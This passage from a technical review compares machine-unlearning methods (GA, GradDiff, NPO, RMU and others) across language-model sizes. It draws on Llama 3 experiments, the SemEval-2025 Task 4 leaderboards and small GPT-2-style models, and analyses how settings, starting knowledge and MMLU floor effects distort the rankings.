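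Yang and colleagues' tests of different versions of NPO and RMU on Qwen2.5 also offer some support. NPO matched RMU on verbatim recall of the retain set only at the largest size, so it gained on RMU above 3 billion parameters in both Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

RMU's poor result on the 8-billion model seems to reflect badly chosen settings more than the method itself. The model lost 40 per cent of what it should have kept and only 12 per cent of what it should have removed. RMU requires choosing a layer and a scale, but the grid search didn't vary either. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a benchmarking framework, tries three layers, three scales and three learning rates for RMU on the 1-billion Llama model alone.

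### Kendall's tau and the near-ties

The table below ranks the four methods by forgetting alone, from most to least thorough. The last column gives Kendall's $\tau$ between each ranking and the one at 8 billion parameters.

| Forget set and size | Order | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, 1B | GA, NPO, RMU, GradDiff | 0.67 |
| Rare, 3B | NPO, GradDiff, GA, RMU | −0.33 |
| Rare, 8B | GA, RMU, NPO, GradDiff | |
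| Popular, 1B | GA, NPO, GradDiff, RMU | 0.67 |
| Popular, 3B | GA, GradDiff, RMU, NPO | 0 |
| Popular, 8B | GA, NPO, RMU, GradDiff | |

The ranking of the methods on the 1-billion model is a better predictor of their ranking on the 8-billion model than the ranking on the 3-billion model is. Near-ties between methods at 3 billion parameters probably explain this, since it would be strange for size itself to have that effect.

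On popular facts, GradDiff, RMU and NPO are within 0.010 of one another at that size. GA ranks first at both 3 and 8 billion parameters, which gives three concordant pairs, and the other three pairs are all discordant. $\tau$ is therefore 0, the lowest value possible when GA ranks first at both sizes. Differences too small to matter among the other three methods could have produced any value from 0 to 1.

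On rare facts, NPO, GradDiff and GA are within 0.004 of one another, and reordering just those three could move $\tau$ anywhere between −0.67 and 0.33. The 3-billion model scored 0.027 on the rarest questions before it was taught any of them, and the three methods brought it back to about 0.05. They can't be ranked by forgetting here because all three left almost nothing to remove.

The ranking of the methods on the retain set changes less with model size. On popular facts, it is the same at 1 and 3 billion parameters, and only NPO and RMU swap places at 8 billion.

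### Starting knowledge

The reversal may not be due to size, because the two smaller models had barely learned the material before unlearning began, while the 8-billion model knew it almost perfectly. After five passes of fine-tuning, the 1-billion model scored 0.160 on the rare facts, the 3-billion model 0.211 and the 8-billion model 0.969. On the retain set, they scored 0.129, 0.341 and 0.989.

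Borisiuk and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what can be concluded from the smaller models' results, and they treat 8 billion parameters as the smallest useful size for studying popularity. But in their additional test, Gemma 7B, a Google model nearly as large as the largest Llama tested, reached only 0.46 on the rare facts and 0.50 on the retain set, which suggests that size isn't what matters here.

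Weak starting knowledge could cause the reversal by itself. A fact the model has barely learned is presumably easy to erase, so a retain loss should matter most when the retain facts are weakly learned. On the 3-billion model, the two methods with a retain loss kept far more of the retain set after unlearning popular facts (94 per cent for GradDiff and 72 for RMU) than the two without one (37 for NPO and 26 for GA). The 1-billion model shows the same order with smaller gaps. On the 8-billion model, where nearly every retain fact was firmly learned, NPO kept 84 per cent without a retain loss.

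The Qwen2.5 results only partly fit this account. Yang and colleagues' starting models recalled the retain set about equally well at all three sizes, and the ranking by utility was stable, as expected if unequal knowledge were the main cause of reversals. But NPO still damaged verbatim recall much less at 7 billion parameters than at the smaller sizes, even though starting knowledge was equal and NPO had a retain term, so something else must have contributed.

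One could separate the two causes with fairly little compute by saving the 8-billion-parameter model early in fine-tuning, when it scores about 0.34 on the retain set, and unlearning from that point. If RMU then beats NPO, the reversal comes from how well the model knew the facts.

### Learning rate and other settings

The learning rate is another possible cause. Borisiuk and colleagues varied it only on the 8-billion-parameter model, with the larger forget sets of 1,750 questions. The forget and retain scores for rare facts follow.

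| Method | $1\times10^{-5}$ | $2\times10^{-5}$ | $3\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.941, 0.985 | 0.021, 0.038 | 0.000, 0.000 |
| GradDiff | 0.959, 0.988 | 0.569, 0.772 | 0.454, 0.728 |
| NPO | 0.954, 0.988 | 0.316, 0.492 | 0.047, 0.187 |
| RMU | 0.931, 0.978 | 0.895, 0.909 | 0.741, 0.354 |

At the lowest rate, GA does almost nothing. Doubling the rate destroys nearly all of the model's knowledge of the benchmark, including the facts it was supposed to keep. A usable setting presumably lies between these two rates, but the tests don't cover that range.

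The same doubling moves RMU from first place in forgetting to last, so $\tau$ between the two rankings is 0 on the same model. The four methods are within 0.028 of one another at the lowest rate, so this $\tau$ is as unreliable as those at 3 billion parameters. The large differences at the two higher rates are more informative. At $2\times10^{-5}$, RMU has hardly started to forget, while GA has already destroyed performance on the retain set, so one rate cannot suit both.

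*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer case of the better method depending on the learning rate. It compared RMU with KL Min, a form of gradient ascent that penalizes changes to the model's predictions on retain examples, on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The score was accuracy on the retain set minus accuracy on the forget set, measured on examples held out from the unlearning runs. RMU scored clearly higher at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, where KL Min had no effect, but KL Min scored much higher at $5\times10^{-5}$. Someone who tested only one of these rates would have concluded with some confidence that one method was better.

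The best learning rate may also depend on model size. For ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, the formula in *SL hyperparams*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives lower rates for models with wider layers. For Llama 3, its rate for the 1-billion model is about 1.7 times its rate for the 8-billion model. Nobody has shown that the formula holds for unlearning. If it does, even roughly, a shared rate of $3\times10^{-5}$ is relatively high for the 8-billion model, and the table shows how much a twofold change in the rate can affect the results.

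A different rate would probably not reverse the result for NPO and RMU at 8 billion parameters. On the larger set of popular facts, RMU barely forgets at the two lower rates (0.986 and 0.979). At the highest rate its forget score falls only to 0.818, and it keeps 0.310 of the retain set. NPO at the lowest rate scores 0.942 on the forget set and 0.985 on the retain set, so it both forgets more and retains more than RMU at either of the two lower rates. The result at 3 billion parameters is much less certain. NPO lost most of the retain set there, and a lower rate, which the team did not test, might have preserved it at the same level of forgetting.

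GradDiff's place in the ranking depends just as much on its retain weight $\lambda$. In the size comparison it left the popular facts on the 8-billion model almost untouched, at 0.998, and came last. Borisiuk and colleagues then varied the weight on the same model and the same forget sets:

| $\lambda$ | Rare, forget and retain | Popular, forget and retain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.71, 0.90 | 0.23, 0.54 |
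| 0.20 | 0.74, 0.92 | 0.38, 0.78 |
| 0.30 | 0.77, 0.94 | 0.68, 0.94 |
| 0.40 | 0.80, 0.96 | 0.92, 0.99 |
| 0.60 | 0.82, 0.97 | 0.98, 1.00 |

With $\lambda = 0.20$, GradDiff comes close to NPO's 0.411 and 0.831 on popular facts. With $\lambda = 0.30$, it matches NPO almost exactly on rare facts. Substituting the popular-fact result at 0.20 into the ranking would move GradDiff from last place to second and raise $\tau$ between 3 and 8 billion parameters from 0 to 0.67.

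The size of the forget set has a similar effect. On the 8-billion model at the shared rate, RMU forgets more than any other method when the forget set is 5 per cent of the questions, and less than any other when it is 15 per cent. RMU's score on rare facts falls only from 0.781 to 0.741, while GA's drops from 0.905 to zero. Two passes through a larger set presumably involve more training steps, so the cause may be longer training.

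The same applies beyond UNLamb. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) reports that the best unlearning settings do not carry over between datasets or models. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) avoids choosing one configuration per method, because the rule for choosing can change the ranking. In one set of experiments, it runs each method nine times, usually combining three learning rates with three values of one other setting. It then compares the methods using the best trade-offs between forgetting and retention from all the runs. Using this procedure at each of the three Llama sizes would show whether NPO and RMU really swap ranks.

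### General ability

Unlearning appears to reduce general ability less in larger models, at least on MMLU. After the models unlearned the rare facts with RMU, accuracy dropped from 0.435 to 0.349 on the 1-billion model, from 0.601 to 0.579 on the 3-billion model and from 0.670 to 0.655 on the 8-billion model. The models kept 80, 96 and 98 per cent of their starting scores. The other three methods lowered accuracy by about 5 points on the smallest model and by almost nothing on the largest.

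The contrast is starker when the scores are measured against the 25 per cent that guessing would give. The 1-billion model lost nearly half of its margin over chance, while the 8-billion model lost less than 4 per cent. The larger model's MMLU loss also doesn't seem to track the damage to its retain-set score. RMU cut that score by more than a third in the same run that lowered MMLU by 1.5 points.

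HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, shows no such improvement. Across the four methods and both forget sets, scores fell by 3 to 4 points on the 1-billion model, 4 to 5 on the 3-billion model and 3 to 4 on the 8-billion model. Only one of the two tests therefore supports the claim that unlearning does less damage to the general abilities of larger models.

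The largest HellaSwag drop at 8 billion parameters, from 0.788 to 0.744, came from GradDiff on popular facts, a run that left the forget and retain scores almost unchanged. It seems unlikely that unlearning with so little effect caused the largest drop. Perhaps the "before" scores came from a different version of the model or a different test setup, in which case some of the apparent drop is unrelated to unlearning.

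Comparing the methods with one another avoids this problem, since they all share any error in the starting score. After rare-fact unlearning, RMU has the lowest MMLU at every size. It trails the other three by about 4 points at 1 billion parameters, about 1 at 3 billion and about 1.4 at 8 billion, so the gap shrinks between the two smaller models but not between 3 and 8 billion.

Results from the other forget-set sizes cannot extend the comparison, because the conditions must have differed. Unlearning 5 per cent of the facts with GradDiff hardly affected the 8-billion model, yet its MMLU score afterwards was 0.548, about 12 points below the starting score of 0.670 listed in the main comparison. In this second set of results, MMLU fell to 0.38 when GA collapsed at 15 per cent, so the mild losses in the main comparison do not guarantee that general ability survives a harsher run.

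### Two claims about larger models

Borisiuk and colleagues write that popular facts are harder to remove from larger models, which often lose related knowledge in the process. Yet they also advise that unlearning is most effective on models with at least 8 billion parameters.

The advice about 8 billion parameters makes sense for experiments, because they can't test whether a method removes a fact the model never learned. It is weaker as a claim about effectiveness, because one of the cleanest results in the study comes from the 3-billion-parameter model. GradDiff cut that model's score on rare facts from 0.211 to 0.048 and kept 94 per cent of the retain set. The model had learned those facts weakly, so they were probably easy to remove, which again suggests that starting knowledge is what matters.

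The claim that larger models struggle more with unlearning rests mostly on results from GA. On the 8-billion model, GA left the retain score at 0.867 after unlearning rare facts and at 0.409 after popular ones. One unlearned 8-billion model answered that the capital of France was "LaBaguette". But of the four methods, only RMU did more relative damage on the 8-billion model than on the 3-billion one. After popular-fact unlearning, GA kept 41 per cent of the retain set at 8 billion parameters and 26 per cent at 3 billion. On questions that shared a subject with the forgotten facts, NPO kept 77 per cent at 8 billion and 16 per cent at 3 billion.

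The difference between popular and rare facts under the same settings does grow, but the comparison is not fair. GA brought the popular facts down to 0.191 and the rare ones only to 0.633, so it would be expected to do more damage when unlearning the popular set.

The result changes when the runs compared forget about equally much. In the GradDiff and NPO pairs below, forgetting popular facts damages the retain set no more than forgetting rare ones. With $\lambda = 0.10$, GradDiff takes the rare facts to 0.71 and keeps 0.90 of the retain set, and with $\lambda = 0.30$ it takes the popular facts to 0.68 and keeps 0.94. On the 15 per cent sets, NPO reaches 0.047 on rare facts at the highest learning rate, with 0.187 retained, and 0.059 on popular facts at the middle rate, with 0.223 retained. RMU is an exception, as it badly damages the retain set before it forgets much of the popular facts.

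*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) found support in other models for the wider idea that frequent facts are harder to unlearn. In UNLamb, however, popularity is also tied to where the knowledge came from. The 8-billion model already knew about half of the popular answers from pretraining and had learned nearly all of the rare ones during fine-tuning. Chew and colleagues found that NPO removed fine-tuned knowledge much faster than pretrained knowledge from two image-and-text models, so the popular facts should have been slower to remove. NPO did the opposite here, lowering the popular facts to 0.411 while the rare ones stayed at 0.763. Borisiuk and colleagues varied the learning rate and $\lambda$ only at 8 billion parameters, so there are no matched runs on the smaller models to show whether popularity matters more as models grow.

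## One competition run on a 1-billion and a 7-billion model

In the Llama 3 comparison, one team chose the settings for all four methods. In a competition, many teams enter, and each has a reason to tune its own method well. SemEval, a yearly series of contests in language processing, ran one on unlearning in 2025 and scored the entries on the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, an open model family. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and results. The organizers went no larger than 7 billion parameters because most participants had little compute. The rankings at the two sizes agree only moderately, and some of the largest changes in rank have causes other than model size.

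### Task data and scoring

The data consists of 1,387 short documents, divided almost equally between a forget set and a retain set. There are 393 invented stories, 405 invented biographies with details such as phone numbers and home addresses, and 589 real biographies from Wikipedia. The organizers fine-tuned both models to memorize all of them. Teams developed their methods on a public part of the data and submitted code, which the organizers ran on a private part with a one-hour time limit.

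The two models differ in more than size. The 7-billion model is a version trained to follow instructions, and the 1-billion model is not.

For each type of document, the organizers tested whether the model could complete a document (scored with ROUGE-L) and whether it could answer questions about it (scored by exact match). Two tests on three types of document, for both the forget set and the retain set, give 12 scores. The organizers subtracted the forget scores from 1, so that higher is always better, and combined all 12 in a harmonic mean:

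$$T = \frac{12}{\sum_{i=1}^{12} 1/s_i}$$

A single low score greatly reduces this task score. Eleven scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.83 but a harmonic mean of 0.37, and a single zero makes $T$ zero. A model that has forgotten nothing and a model that has lost everything therefore both get 0.

The next component measures resistance to membership inference, the detection of training texts that MUSE's privacy score also tests. The attack uses the model's loss, which is usually lower on texts it was trained on. AUC is the probability that a biography from the forget set has a lower loss than a similar one the model never saw, so 0.5 means that the attacker can only guess. The score is

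$$M = 1 - 2\,|\text{AUC} - 0.5|$$

$M$ is 0 if the model has forgotten far too little (AUC of 1) or, as on MUSE, far too much (AUC of 0).

The last component is accuracy on MMLU, and the final score is the plain average of the three. Under this formula, a ruined model can beat an untouched one. At 7 billion parameters, an untouched model gets about 0.165, all of it from MMLU. An entry called Cyber for AI also had a task score of 0, with an MMLU accuracy of 0.229, about what guessing would give. But its model no longer treated forgotten and unseen texts differently, so $M$ was 0.999 and the final score was 0.409.

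To keep such entries from winning, the organizers required an MMLU score above 0.371 on the 7-billion model, which is 75 per cent of the starting score. They set no threshold on the 1-billion model because its MMLU score was close to chance before unlearning.

### Thirteen teams on both leaderboards

The table covers the 13 teams that appear on both official leaderboards, published by SemEval (2024). Places are counted among these teams only. Two team names are partly masked on the leaderboards, so the table gives only the visible parts, hk and ma.

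| Team | Place, 7B | Place, 1B | 7B: final, task, MIA, MMLU | 1B: final, task, MIA, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 1 | 1 | 0.706, 0.827, 0.847, 0.443 | 0.688, 0.964, 0.857, 0.242 |
| ZJUKLAB | 2 | 4 | 0.487, 0.944, 0.048, 0.471 | 0.483, 0.915, 0.292, 0.243 |
| YNU | 3 | 6 | 0.470, 0.834, 0.139, 0.436 | 0.412, 0.955, 0.039, 0.244 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 4 | 3 | 0.376, 0.387, 0.256, 0.485 | 0.485, 0.412, 0.793, 0.250 |
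| ishumei-Chinchunmei | 5 | 11 | 0.326, 0.496, 0, 0.481 | 0.096, 0.047, 0, 0.241 |
| hk | 6 | 9 | 0.308, 0.433, 0, 0.492 | 0.205, 0.378, 0, 0.236 |
| GIL-IIMAS UNAM | 7 | 5 | 0.308, 0.478, 0, 0.446 | 0.416, 0, 0.980, 0.269 |
| Atyaephyra | 8 | 2 | 0.273, 0.348, 0.014, 0.456 | 0.586, 0.887, 0.622, 0.248 |
| Lacuna Inc. | 9 | 10 | 0.251, 0.283, 0, 0.469 | 0.177, 0.289, 0, 0.243 |
| APT | 10 | 8 | 0.169, 0.100, 0.021, 0.385 | 0.357, 0.837, 0, 0.236 |
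| JU-CSE-NLP'25 | 11 | 7 | 0.165, 0, 0, 0.495 | 0.397, 0, 0.929, 0.261 |
| Tsotsa | 12 | 12= | 0.165, 0, 0, 0.495 | 0.080, 0, 0, 0.241 |
| ma | 13 | 12= | 0.154, 0, 0, 0.463 | 0.080, 0, 0, 0.239 |

Of the 78 pairs of teams, 57 have the same order at both sizes, 20 have the opposite order and one is tied at 1 billion parameters. Kendall's $\tau$ is therefore $(57-20)/78 \approx 0.47$. For unrelated rankings of 13 teams, $\tau$ would average zero with a standard deviation of about 0.21, so this much agreement is unlikely to be luck. Ranking by the task score alone gives 0.44, so the combined formula isn't the only reason the agreement is moderate.

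Bronec and Helcl (2025) built Atyaephyra from NPO and LoRA, with added terms to stabilize training. It climbed the most of any system, from eighth place on the 7-billion model to second on the 1-billion model, because of a software bug that, according to Ramakrishna and colleagues, made its code exit early on the 7-billion model. The team fixed the bug before the 1-billion runs. Without Atyaephyra, $\tau$ rises to 0.56.

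GIL-IIMAS UNAM used a different method at each size. On the 7-billion model, it applied gradient ascent selectively and then trained on the retain set. On the 1-billion model, it computed the parameter changes associated with learning the forget set and subtracted them. Its rise from seventh to fifth place is therefore not evidence of how either method depends on size. Leaving GIL-IIMAS UNAM out as well brings $\tau$ to 0.58.

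The ishumei-Chinchunmei team had the largest fall, from fifth place to eleventh, which is harder to explain. It minimized the reciprocal of the ordinary training loss on the forget set, and its task score was 0.496 on the larger model but only 0.047 on the smaller one. The smaller model may have forgotten too little. When the organizers ran standard methods such as GradDiff and NPO with identical settings at both sizes, they saw too much forgetting at 7 billion parameters and too little at 1 billion.

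JU-CSE-NLP'25 moved the other way, ranking four places higher on the 1-billion model than on the 7-billion model. Its scores on the 7-billion model match those of an untouched model, so its code apparently changed almost nothing, perhaps because it ran out of time. On the 1-billion model it had a task score of 0 and an $M$ of 0.929, which suggests that it ruined the model.

The organizers also accepted up to five code files per team and listed the best result, so a team's two scores may not come from the same code.

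### The AILS-NTUA and ZJUKLAB systems

AILS-NTUA came first at both sizes, which is the best evidence for stability in the competition. *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Premptis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GradDiff with LoRA that splits the forget set into small chunks and unlearns them one after another. During training, a fixed number of retain examples follows each forget example. The team chose its settings on the 7-billion model, and they also worked well on the smaller one.

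The resistance score $M$ depended heavily on training length. Increasing the number of passes through each chunk from four to seven lowered the AUC from 0.94 to 0.29 and raised $M$ from 0.12 to 0.58. That changes the final score by 0.15, slightly more than the gap between third and fifth place on the 7-billion leaderboard. If a method makes one size of model forget faster than the other, the same number of passes can produce a very different $M$ at each size and change the team's place, even though a little retuning could remove the difference.

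ZJUKLAB, which came second at 7 billion parameters with a score of 0.487, tried to avoid this problem by combining two models. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, trained two sets of LoRA matrices with NPO and two retain terms, using settings that made one model forget too much and the other too little. They then merged the two sets by discarding the smaller changes, resolving conflicts in the direction of the changes and averaging the rest. In their own tests the merged model had an almost perfect $M$ of 0.997 and a final score of 0.806, but in the official run $M$ was 0.048. They suggest that differences between the two datasets may explain the gap.

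### SHA256 at both sizes

SHA256 is the clearest case of a method that seems to fail as the model grows. To find the layers in which OLMo stores facts, Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, corrupted the name in a question, then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see where the right answer came back. They found that layers 0 to 5 mattered most in both models, so they trained only those layers, using a form of GradDiff whose retain weight rises with the loss on the retain set.

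By raw score, Agrawal and Huang's team, SHA256, was in the top two at both model sizes. The official table confirms their claim of second place at 1 billion parameters, where SHA256 scored 0.652 and AILS-NTUA scored 0.688. On the 7-billion model, SHA256 had a task score of 0.964 and a final score of 0.711, slightly higher than the winner's 0.706. But its MMLU score had fallen to 0.275, and the organizers excluded the entry.

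The team measured a fall in MMLU accuracy from 0.509 to 0.275 on the 7-billion-parameter model, a loss of 46 per cent. On the 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from about 0.27 to 0.243, and Agrawal and Huang report that the method kept 88 per cent of the starting accuracy. The method seems to do much more damage to a large model than to a small one.

However, a model that guessed every answer would still score 0.25. That is 93 per cent of the 1-billion model's starting score of 0.27, and more than SHA256 kept. The 7-billion model lost 90 per cent of its margin above chance, while the 1-billion model fell from two points above chance to slightly below it. The smaller model's general knowledge may have been damaged just as much, but MMLU can't measure this because the model's score was already close to chance (a floor effect).

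This weakens the team's conclusion that larger models need fewer update steps. The 1-billion model's MMLU could hardly have fallen further with more steps, so comparing the two sizes does not test this conclusion. Agrawal and Huang also suggest that their method overfitted the private data, which they put at about twice the size of the public data. A larger dataset would mean more steps, but the organizers' total of 4,394 examples includes 2,780 public ones, leaving only about 1,600 private ones. On the public data, the team trained layers 0 to 5 of the 7-billion model for eight passes and measured an MMLU of 0.410, so the damage can vary a great deal at a single size.

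The conclusion may still be right. With the same settings, the organizers' standard methods made the larger model forget too much and the smaller one too little, and larger GPT-Neo models also needed fewer passes. One could test the conclusion directly by saving both OLMo models at regular intervals during unlearning and measuring their general ability on a test where the 1-billion model starts well above chance.

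### How the floor changes the order

The results for the 7-billion model can show how a floor effect alone affects a ranking. If every model in the competition had scored 0.25 on MMLU, with the other two components unchanged, four of the entries would compare as follows. NeuroReset and Cyber for AI are among the six entries that the organizers excluded for low MMLU.

| Entry | Task | MIA | MMLU | Final score | Final score with MMLU at 0.25 |
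|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 | 0.414 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 | 0.408 |
| NeuroReset | 0.152 | 0.876 | 0.232 | 0.420 | 0.426 |
| Cyber for AI | 0 | 0.999 | 0.229 | 0.409 | 0.416 |

Both destructive entries overtake both of the others, although the forgetting is unchanged. At 7 billion parameters, the real MMLU scores differ by up to 0.27, which makes a difference of almost 0.09 in the final score. At 1 billion, they range from 0.229 to 0.269, which makes a difference of at most 0.013.

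The actual 1-billion leaderboard shows the same pattern. Eight of its 24 entries have a task score of 0 and an $M$ above 0.8. Seven of these rank above APT, which had a task score of 0.837, and one, GIL-IIMAS UNAM, also ranks above YNU, which had a task score of 0.955. These entries rank higher because of their high $M$. An MMLU penalty as large as the one at 7 billion parameters would have reversed these rankings, provided that APT and YNU had kept most of their general ability.

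Even the small differences that remain can decide a place. Mr. Snuffleupagus, which used an adaptive form of RMU (Dosajh and Sanghi, 2025, *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4*), lost to ZJUKLAB by 0.111 at 7 billion parameters and beat it by 0.002 at 1 billion. On the smaller model, ZJUKLAB led on the sum of task score and $M$, 1.207 to 1.205, but Mr. Snuffleupagus finished ahead because it scored 0.250 on MMLU to ZJUKLAB's 0.243. Both MMLU scores are what one would expect from guessing, and with roughly 14,000 questions, each has a standard error of about 0.004. The apparent rank reversal between a form of RMU and a form of NPO is therefore not evidence that model size changes which method works better.

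The organizers' utility threshold would not have excluded any entry on the 1-billion model, because three quarters of 0.27 is about 0.20, and a model that guesses scores higher than that. A threshold on the margin over chance makes more sense, but the 1-billion model starts with a margin of only about two points. At 7 billion parameters the three-quarters rule removes the ruined models, though it is lenient, since a model can lose half of its margin over chance and still pass.

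All six entries excluded at 7 billion parameters appear on the 1-billion leaderboard, in second, eighth and tenth to thirteenth place. Restoring them to the 7-billion ranking would hardly change the agreement between the two rankings ($\tau$ is 0.48 for the 19 teams), but it would put SHA256 first instead of AILS-NTUA.

A good MMLU score on the larger model doesn't rule out serious damage either. ZJUKLAB's merged model still scored 0.480 on MMLU in the team's own tests. When Xu and colleagues asked it 50 common-knowledge questions that needed a written answer, it scored 0.35, down from 0.88 before unlearning. When asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in, it produced a string of sixes.

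## Models trained from scratch at 20 to 210 million parameters

In the Llama 3 comparison, the smaller models had barely learned the facts they were supposed to forget. Training models from scratch avoids this problem because researchers control the training data and how often each fact appears in it. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach) used this approach with four GPT-2-style models of 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters. Unlearning still stopped the larger models from answering questions about a fact, but they were more likely than the smaller ones to state that fact when completing a biography.

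The training data describes 10,000 invented people. Each has a six-sentence biography giving their birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city, and six question-answer pairs about the same facts. Half of the people form the retain set. The rest fall into three groups of about 1,670, called high-count, low-count and utility. Biographies in the high-count group appear ten times as often as the others, each time in newly drawn wording. The models were trained on everyone's biography but on question-answer pairs only for the retain set, so they had to answer questions about anyone else using what they learned from the biographies.

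After 100 passes through the data, the models completed biographies with about 99 per cent accuracy and answered the unseen questions with about 80 per cent accuracy in every group, so models of all sizes started with roughly equal knowledge. Even the smallest model had enough space to store the facts. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues estimated, it could hold about 72 million bits, and the facts about all 10,000 people come to around one million bits by a rough count.

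### One fact in two tests

One of the invented people, Samantha Megan Deleon, studied at Brazosport College and worked at Costco Wholesale. In the question test, the model reads "Which company did Samantha Megan Deleon work for?" and has to answer "Costco Wholesale". In the biography test, it reads her biography up to the employer's name, ending for example with "They developed expertise through", and has to continue with "Costco Wholesale". The team used new wording for these prompts, so the model can't pass just by reciting a memorized sentence. They scored both tests with ROUGE-L.

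Suppose Deleon's employer is a fact to be forgotten. Unlearning uses only the question-answer pair, lowering the probability of "Costco Wholesale" after that question. If the model then answers "Microsoft" but still completes her biography with "Costco Wholesale", it must have kept the fact, because the prompt doesn't contain it and a guess among some 500 companies would rarely be right. A model that had lost the fact would get both wrong. The gap between the question-answering and biography-completion scores therefore measures shallow forgetting.

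Employers are drawn at random from a list of about 500, so each one employs roughly ten people in the retain set. The retain loss trains the model to keep naming Costco Wholesale for its employees, so the model can't solve the task by avoiding those words altogether. A change that depends on both Deleon's name and the question format satisfies both losses and leaves her biography unchanged.

The team compared gradient ascent, SimNPO and refusal training, which teaches the model to answer "I don't know". All three include ordinary training on the retain questions, so the first is GradDiff in the terms used here. The full loss is

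$$L = L_f(y_f|x_f) + \alpha\,L_{CE}(y_r|x_r) + \delta\,L_{CE}(x_f) + \alpha\,L_{CE}(x_r)$$

where $x$ is a question, $y$ its answer, and $L_{CE}$ the ordinary training loss. The third term, with $\delta = 1$, trains the model to keep predicting the wording of the forget questions, including the person's name. Krishnan and colleagues added the question terms to make unlearning more stable. The third may also help preserve what the model associates with the name, which would favour the survival of biographies at every size.

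### Frequency and size

When the 20-million-parameter model unlearned employers, question-answering accuracy fell below 20 per cent for both the high-count and low-count groups, but biography accuracy ended about 20 points higher for the high-count group. Because question-answering accuracy dropped by a similar amount in both groups, this comparison tests the effect of frequency more fairly than the one between popular and rare facts on Llama 3 under shared settings.

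The facts in the high-count group are worded in more varied ways as well as repeated more often, and the varied wording may have made them easier to remove. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on invented facts, and found that facts learned in several wordings were easier to unlearn than facts learned in one. If the same holds for the GPT-2 models, the effect of repetition alone would be larger than 20 points.

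Wu and colleagues also found that a fact is harder to remove when the training text mixes it with facts the model should keep. Every biography here mixes the two, because each run unlearns only one of the six facts. The unlearned fact can therefore be expected to survive to some extent in the biography test at any model size.

Under GradDiff, the gap between biography completion and question answering widened as the models grew, and SimNPO gave a similar pattern. These results are averages over four types of fact and three random seeds, with each score divided by its value before unlearning. With both methods, high-count facts survived better than low-count ones at every size. Krishnan and colleagues published the results as curves without a table of values, so the direction of the size trend is clearer than its steepness.

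These experiments show no rank reversal among the three methods. Refusal training left biography accuracy at 98 per cent or more, so it ranks last at every size if the aim is to remove both forms of the fact. The team suggests the models simply memorize "I don't know", a phrase absent from their earlier training. GradDiff and SimNPO are harder to rank because the team didn't compare their utility at matched levels of forgetting. If those two swapped places between sizes, $\tau$ would be 0.33.

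Differences in the settings could also explain the widening gap. The team searched the same range of learning rates and retain weights for all models, but chose different values for the smaller and larger ones.

| Parameters | Layers | Width | Learning rate | Retain weight $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 8 | 256 | $2\times10^{-4}$ | 20 |
| 50 million | 8 | 512 | $2\times10^{-4}$ | 20 |
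| 124 million | 12 | 768 | $8\times10^{-5}$ | 25 |
| 210 million | 12 | 1,024 | $8\times10^{-5}$ | 25 |

The two larger models were trained at 40 per cent of the smaller models' learning rate and with a higher retain weight. Both changes make unlearning gentler, which could leave more of the biographies intact even if size had no effect. The fairest comparisons are therefore of the 20 million parameter model with the 50 million one, and of the 124 million model with the 210 million one, because the settings and number of layers are the same within each pair. Krishnan and colleagues describe one trend across all four sizes and don't discuss these pairs separately. If the gap widens within both pairs, the settings can't fully explain it.

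### Test formats at 7 and 8 billion parameters

The four GPT-2 models span only a tenfold range in size, and OLMo-7B has about 33 times as many parameters as the largest of them. On a logarithmic scale, extending the trend to 7 billion parameters would mean extrapolating about 1.5 times as far as the range the experiment covers.

Krishnan and colleagues ran a second experiment on OLMo-7B, whose pretraining text is public. They took questions about capitals, book authors and a mixture of Wikipedia facts from the ZSRE collection, then counted how often each subject and its answer occur within 200 tokens of each other in that text. China and Beijing occur together about 28 million times, and Aruba and Oranjestad about 44,000 times. The table gives the median count in each group.

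| Questions | Low-count | Medium-count | High-count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 202,202 | 1,749,344 |
| Book authors | 124 | 7,436 | 21,362 |
| ZSRE | 226 | 1,940 | 185,913 |

Each run unlearned up to 100 facts from the low-count or high-count group, with the medium-count group as the retain set. The team then asked the model reworded questions and had it judge question-and-answer pairs as true or false. Accuracy fell further for low-count facts on both tests. For the same loss of utility, the model either answered more of the reworded questions correctly for high-count facts than for low-count ones, or could no longer answer them for high-count facts but still scored 99 per cent or above on the true-or-false test.

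The true-or-false result may overstate how much knowledge survived. As described, the test uses only correct question-answer pairs from the forget set, so a model that tends to answer "True" would score well without knowing the facts. The prompt's ten worked examples are split evenly between "True" and "False", which should discourage this tendency but may not prevent it. The tendency can't fully explain the result, since low-count scores did fall, but adding false answers about the forgotten facts would make the test much more convincing.

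The OLMo-7B results show that frequent facts can still be hard to unlearn at 7 billion parameters and that the outcome can depend on the test format. They can't show whether the gap keeps growing with size, which would require at least a second OLMo model tested under the same conditions. The GPT-2 models can't serve as that comparison because they learned different facts and their second test was different. The learning rates on OLMo were also at least 16 times lower, and the search for usable settings produced collapsed models more often than effective forgetting.

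The same experiment suggests that MMLU may not be a reliable measure of utility. Short versions of MMLU and HellaSwag showed no damage from unlearning, even in runs where the model became considerably worse at answering ordinary questions without being given examples. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model may therefore have become similarly worse at answering questions, even though its MMLU losses were small.

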